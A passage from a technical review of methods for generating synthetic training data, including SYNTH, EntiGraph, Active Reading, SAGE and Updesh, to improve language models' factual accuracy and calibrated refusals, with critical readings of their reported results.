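Prereq-Tune's biographies are shorter than the standard student's. They contain about as many supported claims (roughly 7 each), but about 9 unsupported ones instead of 14. Training on the same kind of invented data without the first step was very harmful, which is strong evidence that the order of learning matters. The gain on short questions is small.

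Liu and colleagues also tested whether the skill adapter relied on the knowledge adapter. They trained two new knowledge adapters on conflicting facts about invented people. For example, one person was an astrophysicist in one version and an architect in the other. With either adapter in place, the model gave the answer that matched that adapter about 95% of the time. When they removed the knowledge adapter used in training and asked about the invented facts from that training, the model answered 4% of the questions correctly, the same as a model never trained on those facts.

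They also extended the method to teach refusals. On real questions, the student declined 86% of those it couldn't answer, but it also declined 34% of those it could. A more ordinary form of refusal training did almost as well, at 85% and 36%.

A developer could apply Prereq-Tune to grounded conversations by taking the statements for the first step from the passage and using the conversation in the second step. None of these studies tested it on multi-turn dialogue. With this method, the finished student also keeps none of the new facts, which removes one possible reason for using an encyclopedia.

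Training only the attention layers, as Kaplan and colleagues did, is a simpler way to separate skill from knowledge and needs no extra data. On Alpaca, this gave the student 86.0% accuracy on known facts, compared with 79.5% after standard fine-tuning. But a judge model preferred the student's answers to a baseline's 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% after standard fine-tuning. Self-distillation avoided this drop, with a preference rate of 52.3%.

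### Letting the user choose the level of certainty

All these methods set the balance between truthfulness and informativeness once, during training. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a student model to adjust that balance on request. A user might ask for a biography in which at least 90% of the facts are right.

To make the training data, the student model, Mistral 7B, first writes a biography from memory. GPT-4 splits it into atomic facts, and the student classifies each as true or false. The probability it gives to "True" is its confidence in that fact. The procedure then removes facts, starting with those that have the lowest confidence, until Wikipedia supports a target share of the remaining facts, and GPT-4 combines these into a new biography. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 training examples about 450 people.

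The table shows the percentage of biographies of other people that met each target:

| Target | Mistral, no target in the prompt | Mistral, target in the prompt | Trained student, target in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% correct | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% correct | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Prompting alone did nothing useful, and training helped most at the strictest target. Control is still weak, since more than three-quarters of the biographies meant to be entirely correct contained errors. The student's accuracy also doesn't follow the target precisely. A biography with no errors also meets the 90% target, so a user who wanted 90% would have done better to ask for 100%. Gong and colleagues tested only English biographies and one model, which is small and old by late 2026.

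The procedure would need to change before it could work on grounded conversations. It stops removing facts as soon as Wikipedia supports enough of them. In a conversation that is faithful to a Wikipedia passage, Wikipedia already supports everything, so the procedure would remove nothing, however unfamiliar the facts were to the student. The developer would have to base the cut-off on the student's confidence or recall instead. The developer can still use the facts below the cut-off in open-book training.

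## Learning facts from many rewritings of the same article

All the methods above fit the training answers to what the student has already learned. A developer can instead teach the student new facts by showing it each one many times and in many forms, until it can answer without guessing. A single dialogue about the Howrah Bridge is enough to train the student to guess the opening date confidently, but seldom enough for it to learn the date.

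### How much repetition a fact needs

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) planted invented facts in the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

Repeating the same sentence 1,000 times is a poor way to teach a student model a fact. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating a text helped for about 20 exposures, then performance fell sharply because the models overfitted to the wording. With paraphrases, the models kept improving until about 40 exposures. Paraphrasing helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters, and a 1-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with it.

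Varied wording also affects how well a student model can use a fact. A model that has seen only "The Howrah Bridge opened on 3 February 1943" may complete that sentence but be unable to identify which bridge opened on that day, or work out whether people could cross it when India became independent in 1947. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. After training on repeated statements, they often gave roughly the right answer to questions that required applying a fact or combining it with others, but failed under strict marking more often than models trained on varied examples. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if pretraining had presented it in several sentence patterns.

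### How SYNTH multiplies its articles

SYNTH applies this idea to a model's entire training. The French AI company PleIAs and several universities describe it in *It's All Training* (2026). They trained models from scratch on synthetic text alone, with no separate fine-tuning stage.

The source material comes mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 are "vital articles", which Wikipedia's volunteers select for their importance, and the rest cover law, medicine and chemistry. The team used every section of the 10,000 most important articles but only the opening summary of the other 40,000 vital ones. It then generated 100 questions for each segment of text, using this procedure:

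1. A query model, which is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 12B, reads the segment and a set of randomly drawn constraints, and writes a question.
2. A search finds the most similar other paragraph in the source material.
3. A reasoning model reads the question, the segment and the retrieved paragraph. It writes brief notes in a shorthand that includes symbols for certainty, followed by an answer.

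The student gets the question, notes and answer without the paragraphs, so this is closed-book training. Other parts of the corpus are open-book, with up to ten passages in the prompt, and some cover arithmetic, editing and creative writing. The whole corpus has almost 80 billion tokens, about a fifth of them in languages other than English.

The team uses constraints because a single model with rotating instructions kept returning to a few phrasings. Each question gets one option from each row:

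| Constraint | Options |
|---|---|
| Type of question | Information retrieval, problem-solving, analytical, comparative, predictive, integrative |
| Complexity | Simple, moderate, complex |
| User | Expert, professional, informal reader |
| Intended result | Positive (80%), negative (10%), absurd (5%), ambiguous (5%) |
| Language | Any language in the corpus |
| Style (newer questions only) | Direct, indirect, oral |

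The first four rows alone allow 216 combinations. The 20% of questions without a "positive" result call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. For example, a question about how the city celebrated the opening of the Howrah Bridge could require correcting a false assumption. The team included these questions so that its models wouldn't learn to always answer.

SYNTH's 600-million-parameter model trained on 158 billion tokens, or about two passes through the corpus. Its training therefore included roughly 200 questions about each segment, not counting the open-book material. No single fact will appear in all 200, but the main facts in a short summary should recur often enough for small models to learn them quickly.

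### Subjects inside and outside the source articles

The team asked its models what they knew about 500 subjects drawn at random from the source articles. A judge model split the replies into atomic facts and classified each as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Precision leaves out the inconclusive ones:

precision = supported facts ÷ (supported facts + contradicted facts)

The table also gives the share of all facts that are supported, averaged over the subjects. The last three models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only part of their network for each token.

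| Model | Training tokens | Precision | Supported share of all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH 600M | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | about 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | about 5 trillion | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| SYNTH mixture of experts | 50 billion | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE | about 5.1 trillion | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | about 2 trillion | 82.9% | 38.3% |

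SYNTH's 600M model clearly beat Qwen3-0.6B, which had trained on over 200 times as much text. *It's All Training* says that SYNTH models lead on both measures in every size group, but among the mixture-of-experts models, SYNTH has the lowest precision, by about one point. The 79.3% figure for the 600M model also excludes the 47% of its claims that were inconclusive, some of which may be true and others invented.

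The supported share may also favour SYNTH because, as an appendix indicates, the judge checked these claims against the source passages, which for most vital articles are only the opening summaries. If OLMoE correctly stated a fact from further down an article, the judge could have marked it inconclusive. In a later test, the judge had the full articles and found support for 42.5% of OLMoE's claims, compared with 33.1% of its pooled claims in the first test. SYNTH's mixture of experts had 46.0% of its pooled claims supported in the first test, so much of its lead could come from the choice of reference text. The size of this effect is uncertain because the two tests also used different subjects and different versions of the judge.

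The later test covered 600 subjects outside the source articles. The team chose well-reviewed Wikipedia articles and matched them to the original 500 by page views and type of subject. Precision counts only the replies in which the model attempted an answer.

| | SYNTH mixture of experts | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, source subjects | 19.8% | 0.8% |
| Declined, other subjects | 66.8% | 7.2% |
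| Precision, source subjects | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Precision, other subjects | 61.7% | 81.1% |
| Supported facts in attempted answers, other subjects | 960 | 10,581 |
| Contradicted facts in attempted answers, other subjects | 596 | 2,459 |

The SYNTH model evidently learned something about the limits of its knowledge, since a model that refused a fixed share of questions would have declined about equally often in both groups. It declined to answer about 74% of the 302 subjects whose titles never appear in the training text. But it still tried to answer questions about a third of the 600 unfamiliar subjects, and 38% of its checkable claims about them were false. It made about a quarter as many contradicted claims as OLMoE, but an eleventh as many supported ones. OLMoE's web data covers many of these subjects, so there was less reason for OLMoE to decline.

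The refusals may have been effective because the students were trained from scratch. Kang and colleagues found that refusals teach caution only when they accompany questions the student can't answer. The SYNTH team didn't test what its students knew, but the students began with no knowledge. They become familiar with the answered facts through repetition, while the refused questions mostly concern things the corpus never states. A pretrained student would already know some of what a passage leaves out, so more of the same refusals would accompany questions it could answer.

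The certainty symbols in the notes also carry some information. When uncertain symbols outnumbered confident ones, the mixture of experts had a FActScore of 0.41 instead of 0.50, and the 600M model scored 0.40 instead of 0.44. The 56-million-parameter model scored 0.17 either way. All the models made fewer claims when their notes were mostly uncertain. A developer could use the symbols as a rough warning, but the differences in score are too small to make them a reliable filter.

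### Whether grounding explains the precision

*It's All Training* attributes the precision to grounding, because training on answers drawn from real passages rewards verified facts over plausible ones. The first test can't establish this. It covers subjects that appeared in hundreds of the SYNTH models' training questions, so the high precision could come from repetition alone. It also compares the SYNTH models with models that differ in design, tokenizer and data.

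For a more controlled comparison, the team trained two more 600M models with the same design and number of training steps. One was trained on FineWiki, a copy of English Wikipedia, and the other on FinePDFs-Edu, a collection of educational PDFs. Neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers at first, so the team trained both further on conversations and multiple-choice questions.

| Pretraining data | Average on 22 multiple-choice tests | Average on 8 open-ended tests |
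|---|---|---|
| FineWiki | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| FinePDFs-Edu | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |

SYNTH's advantage is large, but it provides little evidence about grounding, because FineWiki is the encyclopedia's own text and can hardly be less faithful to Wikipedia than SYNTH is. The datasets differ in how they present facts and how many they cover. The FineWiki model was trained on the same roughly 9 billion tokens about 17 times, whereas SYNTH turned about 80 million tokens of source text into many different questions and answers. Practice at answering questions also raises multiple-choice scores, and random guessing scores about 25% when there are four options.

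These two models would be useful for testing factual precision, but the team published no precision scores for either. If the FineWiki model matched SYNTH's 79.3% on the 500 subjects, rewriting would have added little precision. If it fell far short, the gain could still come from variety, repetition or refusals rather than grounding. To isolate grounding, the team would need to generate the same 100 questions per segment, have the reasoning model answer them with and without the paragraphs, and train one student on each set of answers.

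The team did run one experiment that removes part of the recipe. It retrained the 600M model without the reasoning notes, keeping the questions and answers the same:

| Test | With notes | Without notes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 24.0% | 25.3% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.6% | 33.5% |
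| NuclearQA (reasoning about nuclear science) | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| ConflictQA (answering from a given context) | 38.5% | 42.4% |

The notes made an average difference of only half a point across the five tests of factual recall, so they don't seem necessary for storing facts. They may help the model avoid misconceptions, though each version was trained only once. The team believes the refusals account for part of the precision gap, but it didn't publish a similar experiment without them.

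### EntiGraph and rewriting what a text implies

EntiGraph is an earlier method for teaching an existing model instead of a new one. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) applied it to 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo took the names and concepts in each text two or three at a time and wrote about how they were related, producing 455 million tokens. The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on this text.

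Training on EntiGraph's rewritings raised the model's accuracy on four-option questions from 39.5% to 56.2% when it had no access to the texts. GPT-4, which generated the rewritings, scored 51.3% under the same conditions, so the gain didn't come only from what GPT-4 already knew. Training on the original texts alone made the model slightly less accurate than the base model, and ordinary paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph. The base model with retrieval scored 60.4%, so training on the rewritings achieved about 80% of the gain from retrieval. Combining retrieval with this training gave 62.6%.

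The researchers explain with a simple model how rewriting can help when it adds no new facts. Suppose a text says that A is related to B, and elsewhere that B is related to C. A student may memorise both statements without learning how A relates to C. Each new document picks two names, and if the text connects them through a chain of statements, spells out the connection. After t documents, the share of relations the student knows is roughly

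accuracy ≈ p + C × [ 1 − Σₖ μₖ (1 − aₖ)ᵗ ]

Here p is the share of facts that the original text states outright, and C is the further share that follows from it. Some connections come up more often than others, so μₖ is the fraction of them that a new document states with probability aₖ. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and levels off at p + C. Faithful rewriting can therefore teach a student what the text states or implies, but nothing beyond that.

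Models trained on rewritings also seem to invent less. When asked for longer summaries of the texts from memory, a model trained on the originals mostly added false claims, while one trained on EntiGraph's rewritings added important true claims and only a few false ones.

### Active Reading and the whole of Wikipedia

In Active Reading, a model generates study strategies suited to each document, such as building a timeline or inventing quiz questions, then applies each strategy to the document to produce training text. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) at Meta (not the Lin of FLAME) describe the method in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*.

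They tested this on 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 4 billion words from each method of rewriting the relevant articles, and then answered without them:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading, general study strategies | 63.3% |
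| Active Reading, strategies for a trivia contest | 66.3% |
| *No training, article in the prompt* | 65.9% |

The question-and-answer set covered slightly more of the tested answers than Active Reading did, so coverage doesn't explain its lower score. Its examples were much more alike than Active Reading's. Infobox conversations, with their repetitive questions, may have the same weakness.

The source of the rewritings also mattered. The 8B student scored 66.3% with data it had generated itself and 62.3% with data from a 70B model. A 70B student also did better with its own data, at 77.1% compared with 71.5%. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may learn best from text close to its own knowledge and level of understanding.

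Adding 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles, still under 2% of the encyclopedia, greatly reduced accuracy on the original questions. The researchers recovered it by raising the learning rate and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. Before that, one version of the model named Geoffrey Hinton as the winner of a 2010 award that he had won in a different year. Hinton appears in the source document, so the model had learned who won the award but not when, and this kind of partial learning produces errors that are hard to spot.

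The team then rewrote 6 million articles into a trillion tokens and trained WikiExpert-8B in four passes on these and a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Its score on the full SimpleQA benchmark rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But its score on a coding test fell from 48.0% to 39.4%. SimpleQA accuracy counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether WikiExpert declined the other questions or guessed.

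### Who checks the rewritings

*It's All Training* criticises both earlier methods for lacking a safeguard against claims that aren't in the source. This is fair for Active Reading, because the prompt that applies a study strategy doesn't tell the model to stay within the document, although Lin and colleagues' paraphrasing prompt forbids added material. They also don't describe a check of the finished text.

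The criticism is only partly fair to EntiGraph. It has no automatic filter, but its developers read a few of the books, checked some of the generated text and found no factual errors. SYNTH's reasoning model receives the source paragraph, but the team describes no step that compares the answer with it afterwards. Automatic classifiers rated the SYNTH corpus highly for educational value and safety, but neither rating measures faithfulness to the source.

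Repetition makes occasional errors less harmful. If a generator writes 100 answers that give the opening year of the Howrah Bridge and gets five wrong, the loss is lowest when the student assigns 95% probability to the right year, so its most likely answer is still correct. An error in the passage itself would appear in nearly all the answers, and the student would learn it thoroughly. The Wikipedia table that dates a duke's title to the year of his birth would have this effect. The student has little chance to memorise details that a generator invents only once, so training on them mainly rewards guessing.

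### Smaller budgets

Most developers can't generate a trillion tokens. *EmbGen* (Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues, 2026) compared several document-based methods with budgets of 5 million and 20 million tokens. Its own method extracts each named entity with a description, merges duplicates and resolves contradictions between descriptions. It then groups similar entities, including ones from different documents, and writes questions about each group. The paper compares this method with others including InstructLab and Knowledge-Instruct, which also use documents to generate questions or instructions with answers.

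The student was Llama 3 8B Instruct. A judge model counted an answer as correct only if its facts agreed with the reference answer and it covered the essentials. These are the results on 250 questions per collection, with 20 million training tokens:

| Method | 20 European cities | 20 articles on US subjects | 10 unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| EntiGraph | 0.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
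| Knowledge-Instruct | 5.4% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| InstructLab | 26.6% | 28.0% | 3.6% |
| EmbGen, default settings | 24.9% | 24.4% | 3.6% |
| EmbGen, best settings | 28.2% | 28.8% | 6.8% |

Lenin and colleagues report an 88.9% improvement over the best competitor on the unrelated articles, which is 17 correct answers instead of nine. They also used the same test questions to choose the best of six EmbGen settings for each collection. With the default settings, EmbGen ties with InstructLab on one collection and scores lower on the other two. EntiGraph's low scores are weak evidence against it, because Lenin and colleagues used its output for fine-tuning instead of continued pretraining, with less than a twentieth of the tokens in the original experiment.

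The low scores across the table suggest that grounding a few million tokens in the right documents doesn't ensure that a student learns what the documents say. More rewritings can help. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 200 Wikipedia passages using seven fixed prompts that restrict the generator to the text, including one for a dialogue between two readers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 58.2% of questions about the passages correctly from memory after training on five rewritings per passage, and 70.7% after training on 27. At larger scales, this simple method matched or beat EntiGraph and Active Reading with the same number of training tokens, so an elaborate procedure may matter less than good prompts and enough text.

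The SYNTH team also tried teaching its finished 600M model a specialised subject. It turned about 93 million tokens of telecommunications standards and Wikipedia articles into 460 million tokens of training data. Fine-tuning on these raised the model's FActScore on the standards from 21.5% to 38.8%, so most of its claims were still unsupported.

Generating the rewritings can take more computing than training a model on them. Producing the SYNTH corpus took about 6,100 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, while pretraining the 600M model took 843. The corpus is public, so other developers can reuse it, but anyone who wants to teach a different set of articles has to generate new rewritings.

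## Grounded and ungrounded data compared on general quality

Besides supplying facts, a passage influences what the simulated user asks and the length and tone of the answers, so grounding could make an assistant more or less useful even where accuracy isn't an issue. A direct test would have the same generator write conversations with and without passages, then train identical student models on equal amounts of each. Nobody appears to have published such a test for Wikipedia conversations, and the nearest equivalent uses medical questions.

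### Medical questions from one generator

*SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of generating medical questions and answers. Qwen3-4B generated all the data, and fresh copies of Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on it with the same settings.

Their own method, SAGE, uses Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the vocabulary with which the US National Library of Medicine indexes research. It first finds the MeSH concepts in 1,000 existing questions. For a single concept, the generator receives the official definition and an angle such as pathology, and writes a multiple-choice question with its reasoning. For a group of concepts, it receives example questions but no definitions, and writes a question that connects the concepts, often as a patient's case. SAGE keeps a question only if its answer matches the majority of three further attempts by the generator. New concepts in the questions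 are the starting points for the next round.

CoT-Self-Instruct uses no source text. Its generator reasons about example questions before writing new ones. WRAP rephrases a source text, in this case the MeSH definitions. Li and colleagues ran these two methods and SAGE three times each. The table shows mean accuracy and, for the average, the standard deviation between runs.

| Training data | PubMedQA | GPQA (medical) | MMLU-Pro (medical) | Average of five tests |
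|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 82.0% | 62.5% | 62.2% | 68.05% ± 0.22 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 74.3% | 53.6% | 62.3% | 63.75% ± 0.10 |
| WRAP | 66.4% | 38.3% | 46.4% | 49.18% ± 0.95 |

One grounded method came first and the other, WRAP, came last. Too little data doesn't explain WRAP's result, because in the main comparison it had 98,000 examples and the other two methods had 10,000 each. Three more document-based methods, including Genie, scored between 46% and 50%. The model that generated the data scored 62.5% with no further training.

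The form of the answers probably explains most of the gap. In one WRAP example, the question is how acute pain differs from other types, and the answer is a single sentence. CoT-Self-Instruct turned the same subject into a patient's case with a paragraph of reasoning, which wrongly attributed sharp pain to the nerve fibres that carry dull pain. Students trained on data like this still scored nearly 15 points higher than those trained on WRAP data. The tests are multiple choice, and working through the options helps, but the WRAP student's responses averaged 57.5 tokens, compared with 230.3 for the SAGE student's.

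Other results in the paper point the same way. Li and colleagues trained the same base model on the human-written training questions for three of the tests, whose answers are often just labels. It scored 57%, 57% and 51%, while SAGE's student scored 65%, 68% and 82%. They also added SAGE's 1,000 starting questions, which come with worked reasoning, to Genie's data. A student trained on this mix scored 53.0%, compared with 63.4% for one trained on the starting questions alone, so Genie's short answers seem to have outweighed the reasoned ones. On summarising doctor-patient conversations, the WRAP student scored 83.6 for similarity to the reference summaries and the CoT-Self-Instruct student scored 83.2.

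Source text doesn't account for most of SAGE's lead over CoT-Self-Instruct either. Without the questions based on definitions, SAGE still scored 66.2%, compared with 68.1% for the full method in the same set of runs. The reduced version used MeSH only as a list of subjects. The list seems to have helped with variety, since two ungrounded methods that let the generator choose its own concepts soon returned to the same common pairs. Li and colleagues also tried replacing SAGE's usual safeguards with a filter that used the definitions to remove contradictory questions. Accuracy fell to 64.5%, which they blame on the 4-billion-parameter model that did the checking.

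Close rephrasing also did not make the student more truthful. A judge model rated WRAP's training data as highly factual, but the student trained on it hallucinated on 32.7% of the medical questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The rates were 22.6% for CoT-Self-Instruct and 20.6% for SAGE.

### Updesh and the Indian-language Wikipedias

*UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft dataset of 9.5 million examples in English and 13 Indian languages. About 7.3 million are puzzles, mathematics problems and reading exercises that Llama 3.1 405B translated from English. Qwen3-235B wrote the other 2.2 million or so using each language's own Wikipedia. This grounded part includes summaries, stories, translations and dialogues of three to five turns between invented characters. Unlike Wiki-Chat, it doesn't depend on what English Wikipedia covers.

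Native speakers rated 2,000 of the grounded examples in five languages. They judged qualities such as fluency, whether a dialogue stayed on topic, and whether an answer kept to its source. Of about 10,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 2, only 27 were zero. These ratings show that the data is acceptable, but they don't show whether grounding improved it, because the raters didn't score any ungrounded or translated examples.

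Chitale and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's 14B Phi-4 on Updesh and three older collections. Bactrian-X consists of translated instructions, and Aya combines translated and crowdsourced material. IndicAlign, the fine-tuning half of *IndicLLMSuite*, includes Wiki-Chat and Wiki-Conv. The table shows the results for Phi-4. The last column gives the share of head-to-head comparisons that each fine-tuned model won when answering everyday questions from people in India.

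| Training of Phi-4 | Understanding (8 tests) | Generation (5 tests) | Trivia | Reading comprehension | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 34.2 | 68.3 | 54.6 | – |
| Bactrian-X | 49.3 | 24.5 | 67.3 | 48.3 | 26.2% |
| Aya | 54.4 | 13.9 | 71.8 | 60.7 | 8.8% |
| IndicAlign | 51.7 | 13.8 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 66.9% |
| Updesh | 56.6 | 36.6 | 60.1 | 74.4 | 61.8% |

Updesh leads on both averages, but four of the five generation tests are translation tests, and Updesh contains about 418,000 translation exercises. With Llama, Bactrian-X scored higher on understanding (45.4 to 42.9). One version of the *UPDESH* abstract claims significant gains on both understanding and generation, while another claims them only for generation and calls the remaining results "competitive".

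Reading comprehension scores rose by 20 points, while trivia scores fell by eight. This would be expected if the student became better at using a text in its prompt and worse at recalling facts without one. But grounding may account for little of the reading gain, because the translated part contains 700,000 reading exercises.

### Grounded compared with translated

Chitale and colleagues also trained students on each part of Updesh alone. The grounded part gave better results on understanding, although it is less than a third as large as the translated part. Llama scored 48.5 with the grounded part and 41.5 with the translated part, and Phi-4 scored 59.2 and 56.8. The gap on generation was much larger (32.0 to 1.8 for Phi-4), but only the grounded part includes translation exercises.

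They conclude that generating data from native-language articles is better than "naive translation". The experiment can't establish this, because the two parts teach different tasks. A fair test would compare translated English summaries and dialogues with ones based on native-language articles.

Translated data can be a weak baseline. *Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using Continued Pre-training and Synthetic Corpus* (2024) describes a 4-billion-parameter Hindi model that gained nothing from translated examples during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on English examples alone improved how well it followed instructions in Hindi.

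The results on everyday questions are less clear. The 4,399 questions cover health, education, money and law in 11 languages. GPT-4o chose the better answer in almost 92,000 comparisons between seven versions of Phi-4. The version trained only on grounded data won 52.1% of its comparisons, while the one trained only on translated data won 46.4%. The published ranking places the translated-data version higher because it uses Elo ratings, which depend on the order of the comparisons. The win rates are the better guide because each version was compared with every other about equally often.

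But IndicAlign, whose Wikipedia conversations are all translated from English, beat the standard version of Updesh. Updesh beat IndicAlign, with 71.1%, only when Chitale and colleagues halved the maximum length of the training sequences. That change moved the result by nine points, more than the difference between the two datasets. The judge is also a weak point, because GPT-4o agreed with native speakers only 45% to 60% of the time on matters such as fluency when the same researchers compared them.

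### What IndicAlign's results say about Wiki-Chat

Wiki-Chat and Wiki-Conv make up about 59% of IndicAlign's conversations, excluding its millions of dictionary exercises, according to the counts in *IndicLLMSuite*. Results from the IndicAlign student are therefore the closest available evidence on Wiki-Chat, and they are mixed. Training on IndicAlign made Phi-4 much better at everyday questions than training on Bactrian-X or Aya did, but its generation score fell by 20 points.

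Neither result can be attributed to Wiki-Chat alone, because the same student was also trained on how-to guides, answers to real users' prompts, translated human conversations and refusals of harmful requests. How-to guides seem at least as likely as encyclopedia articles to help with questions about savings or insurance. No study appears to have trained one student on IndicAlign with Wiki-Chat and another without it, though the experiment would be simple because the data is public.

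### Questions that only a reader would ask

Among the everyday questions, one in Punjabi asks how to check whether a man demanding your documents is really a government official, and what to do if he isn't. One in Malayalam asks whether someone who wants to build muscle needs protein powder or can get enough protein from food. A generator with an encyclopedia passage in its prompt is unlikely to write either question, because both start from a person's problem rather than an encyclopedia topic.

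Grounded questions tend to start from an answer in the passage. In the Howrah Bridge dialogue, the user asks why the bridge "also" has the name Rabindra Setu and what stood there before it. Someone who hadn't read the passage might not know that the bridge had a second name or a predecessor. A student trained mostly on such questions gets little practice with vague or mistaken questions, or with users who don't know the right term.

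Wiki-Chat's conversations are also narrow in purpose, as most of the intents behind them were requests for information. The developers take the dataset's high lexical diversity as a sign that the intents work, but requests for information would also have high lexical diversity if they covered many different subjects.

Answers may also pick up the tone of their source, or refer to a text that the user can't see. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which covers synthetic pretraining data for Indian languages, includes a prompt for generating textbook chapters based on web pages. Like RefGPT's prompt, it forbids phrases such as "in the above extract". Such a rule removes the most obvious references to the source but not the measured, impersonal style. Stricter grounding can make that style harder to avoid. For example, Sultan and colleagues' sentence-picking step led their generator to copy about half of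 its answers.

Developers can counter some of this. For its creative writing tasks, Updesh has the generator turn an article into a story and then write a request that could have led to it. The student is trained on a plausible request and an answer that doesn't read like an encyclopedia. But grounding guarantees less about the answer as the generator departs further from the article.

### Short contexts for writing, long ones for training

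Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCIMDR*, call a related conflict the "faithfulness-realism dilemma". They wanted to train models to answer questions about scientific papers. A generator that sees only a short extract writes answers that are easy to verify, but the task is easier than real use, where people ask about a whole paper. Showing it the whole paper makes the task realistic, but the generator hallucinates more.

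Their solution uses a different context for each stage:

1. The generator, GPT-5.1, reads a short extract and breaks it into single claims. It then works backwards from a claim, writing a question that the claim answers and the reasoning that leads there.
2. Software puts the question and answer back into the full paper and adds steps to the reasoning that locate the evidence. The student trains on this longer version.

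The method produced about 304,000 question-answer pairs from roughly 19,000 papers, and most of the pairs involve a figure or table. Chen and colleagues report that two 7-billion-parameter student models improved on several tests, especially where the evidence was scattered through a long document.

A developer could write conversations from single Wikipedia paragraphs in the same way, then train the student with the whole article in its prompt. Refusals would need another check, because the full article may contain the missing information. In the Howrah dialogue, "the source doesn't describe the opening" is correct if the generator has only the infobox and first paragraph, but wrong once the full article is in the prompt.

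This approach makes the document realistic but not the user, because the generator that writes the questions has already read the answer. It also does not help with closed-book training.

### Several turns without any passage

If a student model improves after training on Wiki-Chat, the cause may be the multi-turn format rather than the Wikipedia text. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much multi-turn data can achieve without grounding.

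Some conversations are built from a prompt that a real person sent to a chatbot. GPT-4.1 writes either other versions of the prompt, as if the user were unhappy with the first answer, or related questions, as if the user were exploring the subject. These go before the original prompt to make a conversation with two to eight user turns, and a strong model writes the assistant's side. Part of the training data instead comes from "self-talk", in which a model plays both roles.

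The test also adds earlier turns to ordinary prompts. A judge model then compares the student's last answer with the answer the same student gives when it receives the prompt alone. A win rate below 50% means that the earlier turns make the answers worse. In a second comparison, the opponent is an older GPT-4 model answering the prompt alone. The student was Olmo 3 7B after its usual supervised fine-tuning, and each row below adds 10,000 examples:

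| Additional fine-tuning data | Wins against itself | Wins against GPT-4 | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 10.0% | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Built-up conversations only | 42.9% | 24.1% | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Built-up and self-talk | 41.9% | 20.7% | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| The same mixture, cut to two turns | 43.5% | 20.7% | 76.3 | 62.2 |
| The same mixture, cut to one turn | 40.2% | 16.9% | 73.0 | 59.7 |

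Training on ten thousand ungrounded conversations raised the first win rate by almost 13 points. More surprisingly, when every conversation was cut to a single exchange (last row), the student still gained about 10 of the mixture's 12 points against itself and about seven of its 11 against GPT-4. Much of the benefit therefore came from additional chat examples, whatever their length, and turns beyond the second made little difference. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

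The additional fine-tuning also lowered the instruction-following and knowledge scores by between three and nine points. Graf and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning is sensitive to the generator's quality. Adding 10,000 built-up multi-turn conversations to preference training instead raised the model's wins against itself from 35.0% to 41.2% and left the knowledge score almost unchanged.

Developers need the same controls before attributing an improvement from grounded conversations to the passages. Cutting each Wiki-Chat conversation to its first exchange would show how much the later turns add. To isolate the effect of the passages, a developer could compare Wiki-Chat with ungrounded conversations of the same length from the same generator.
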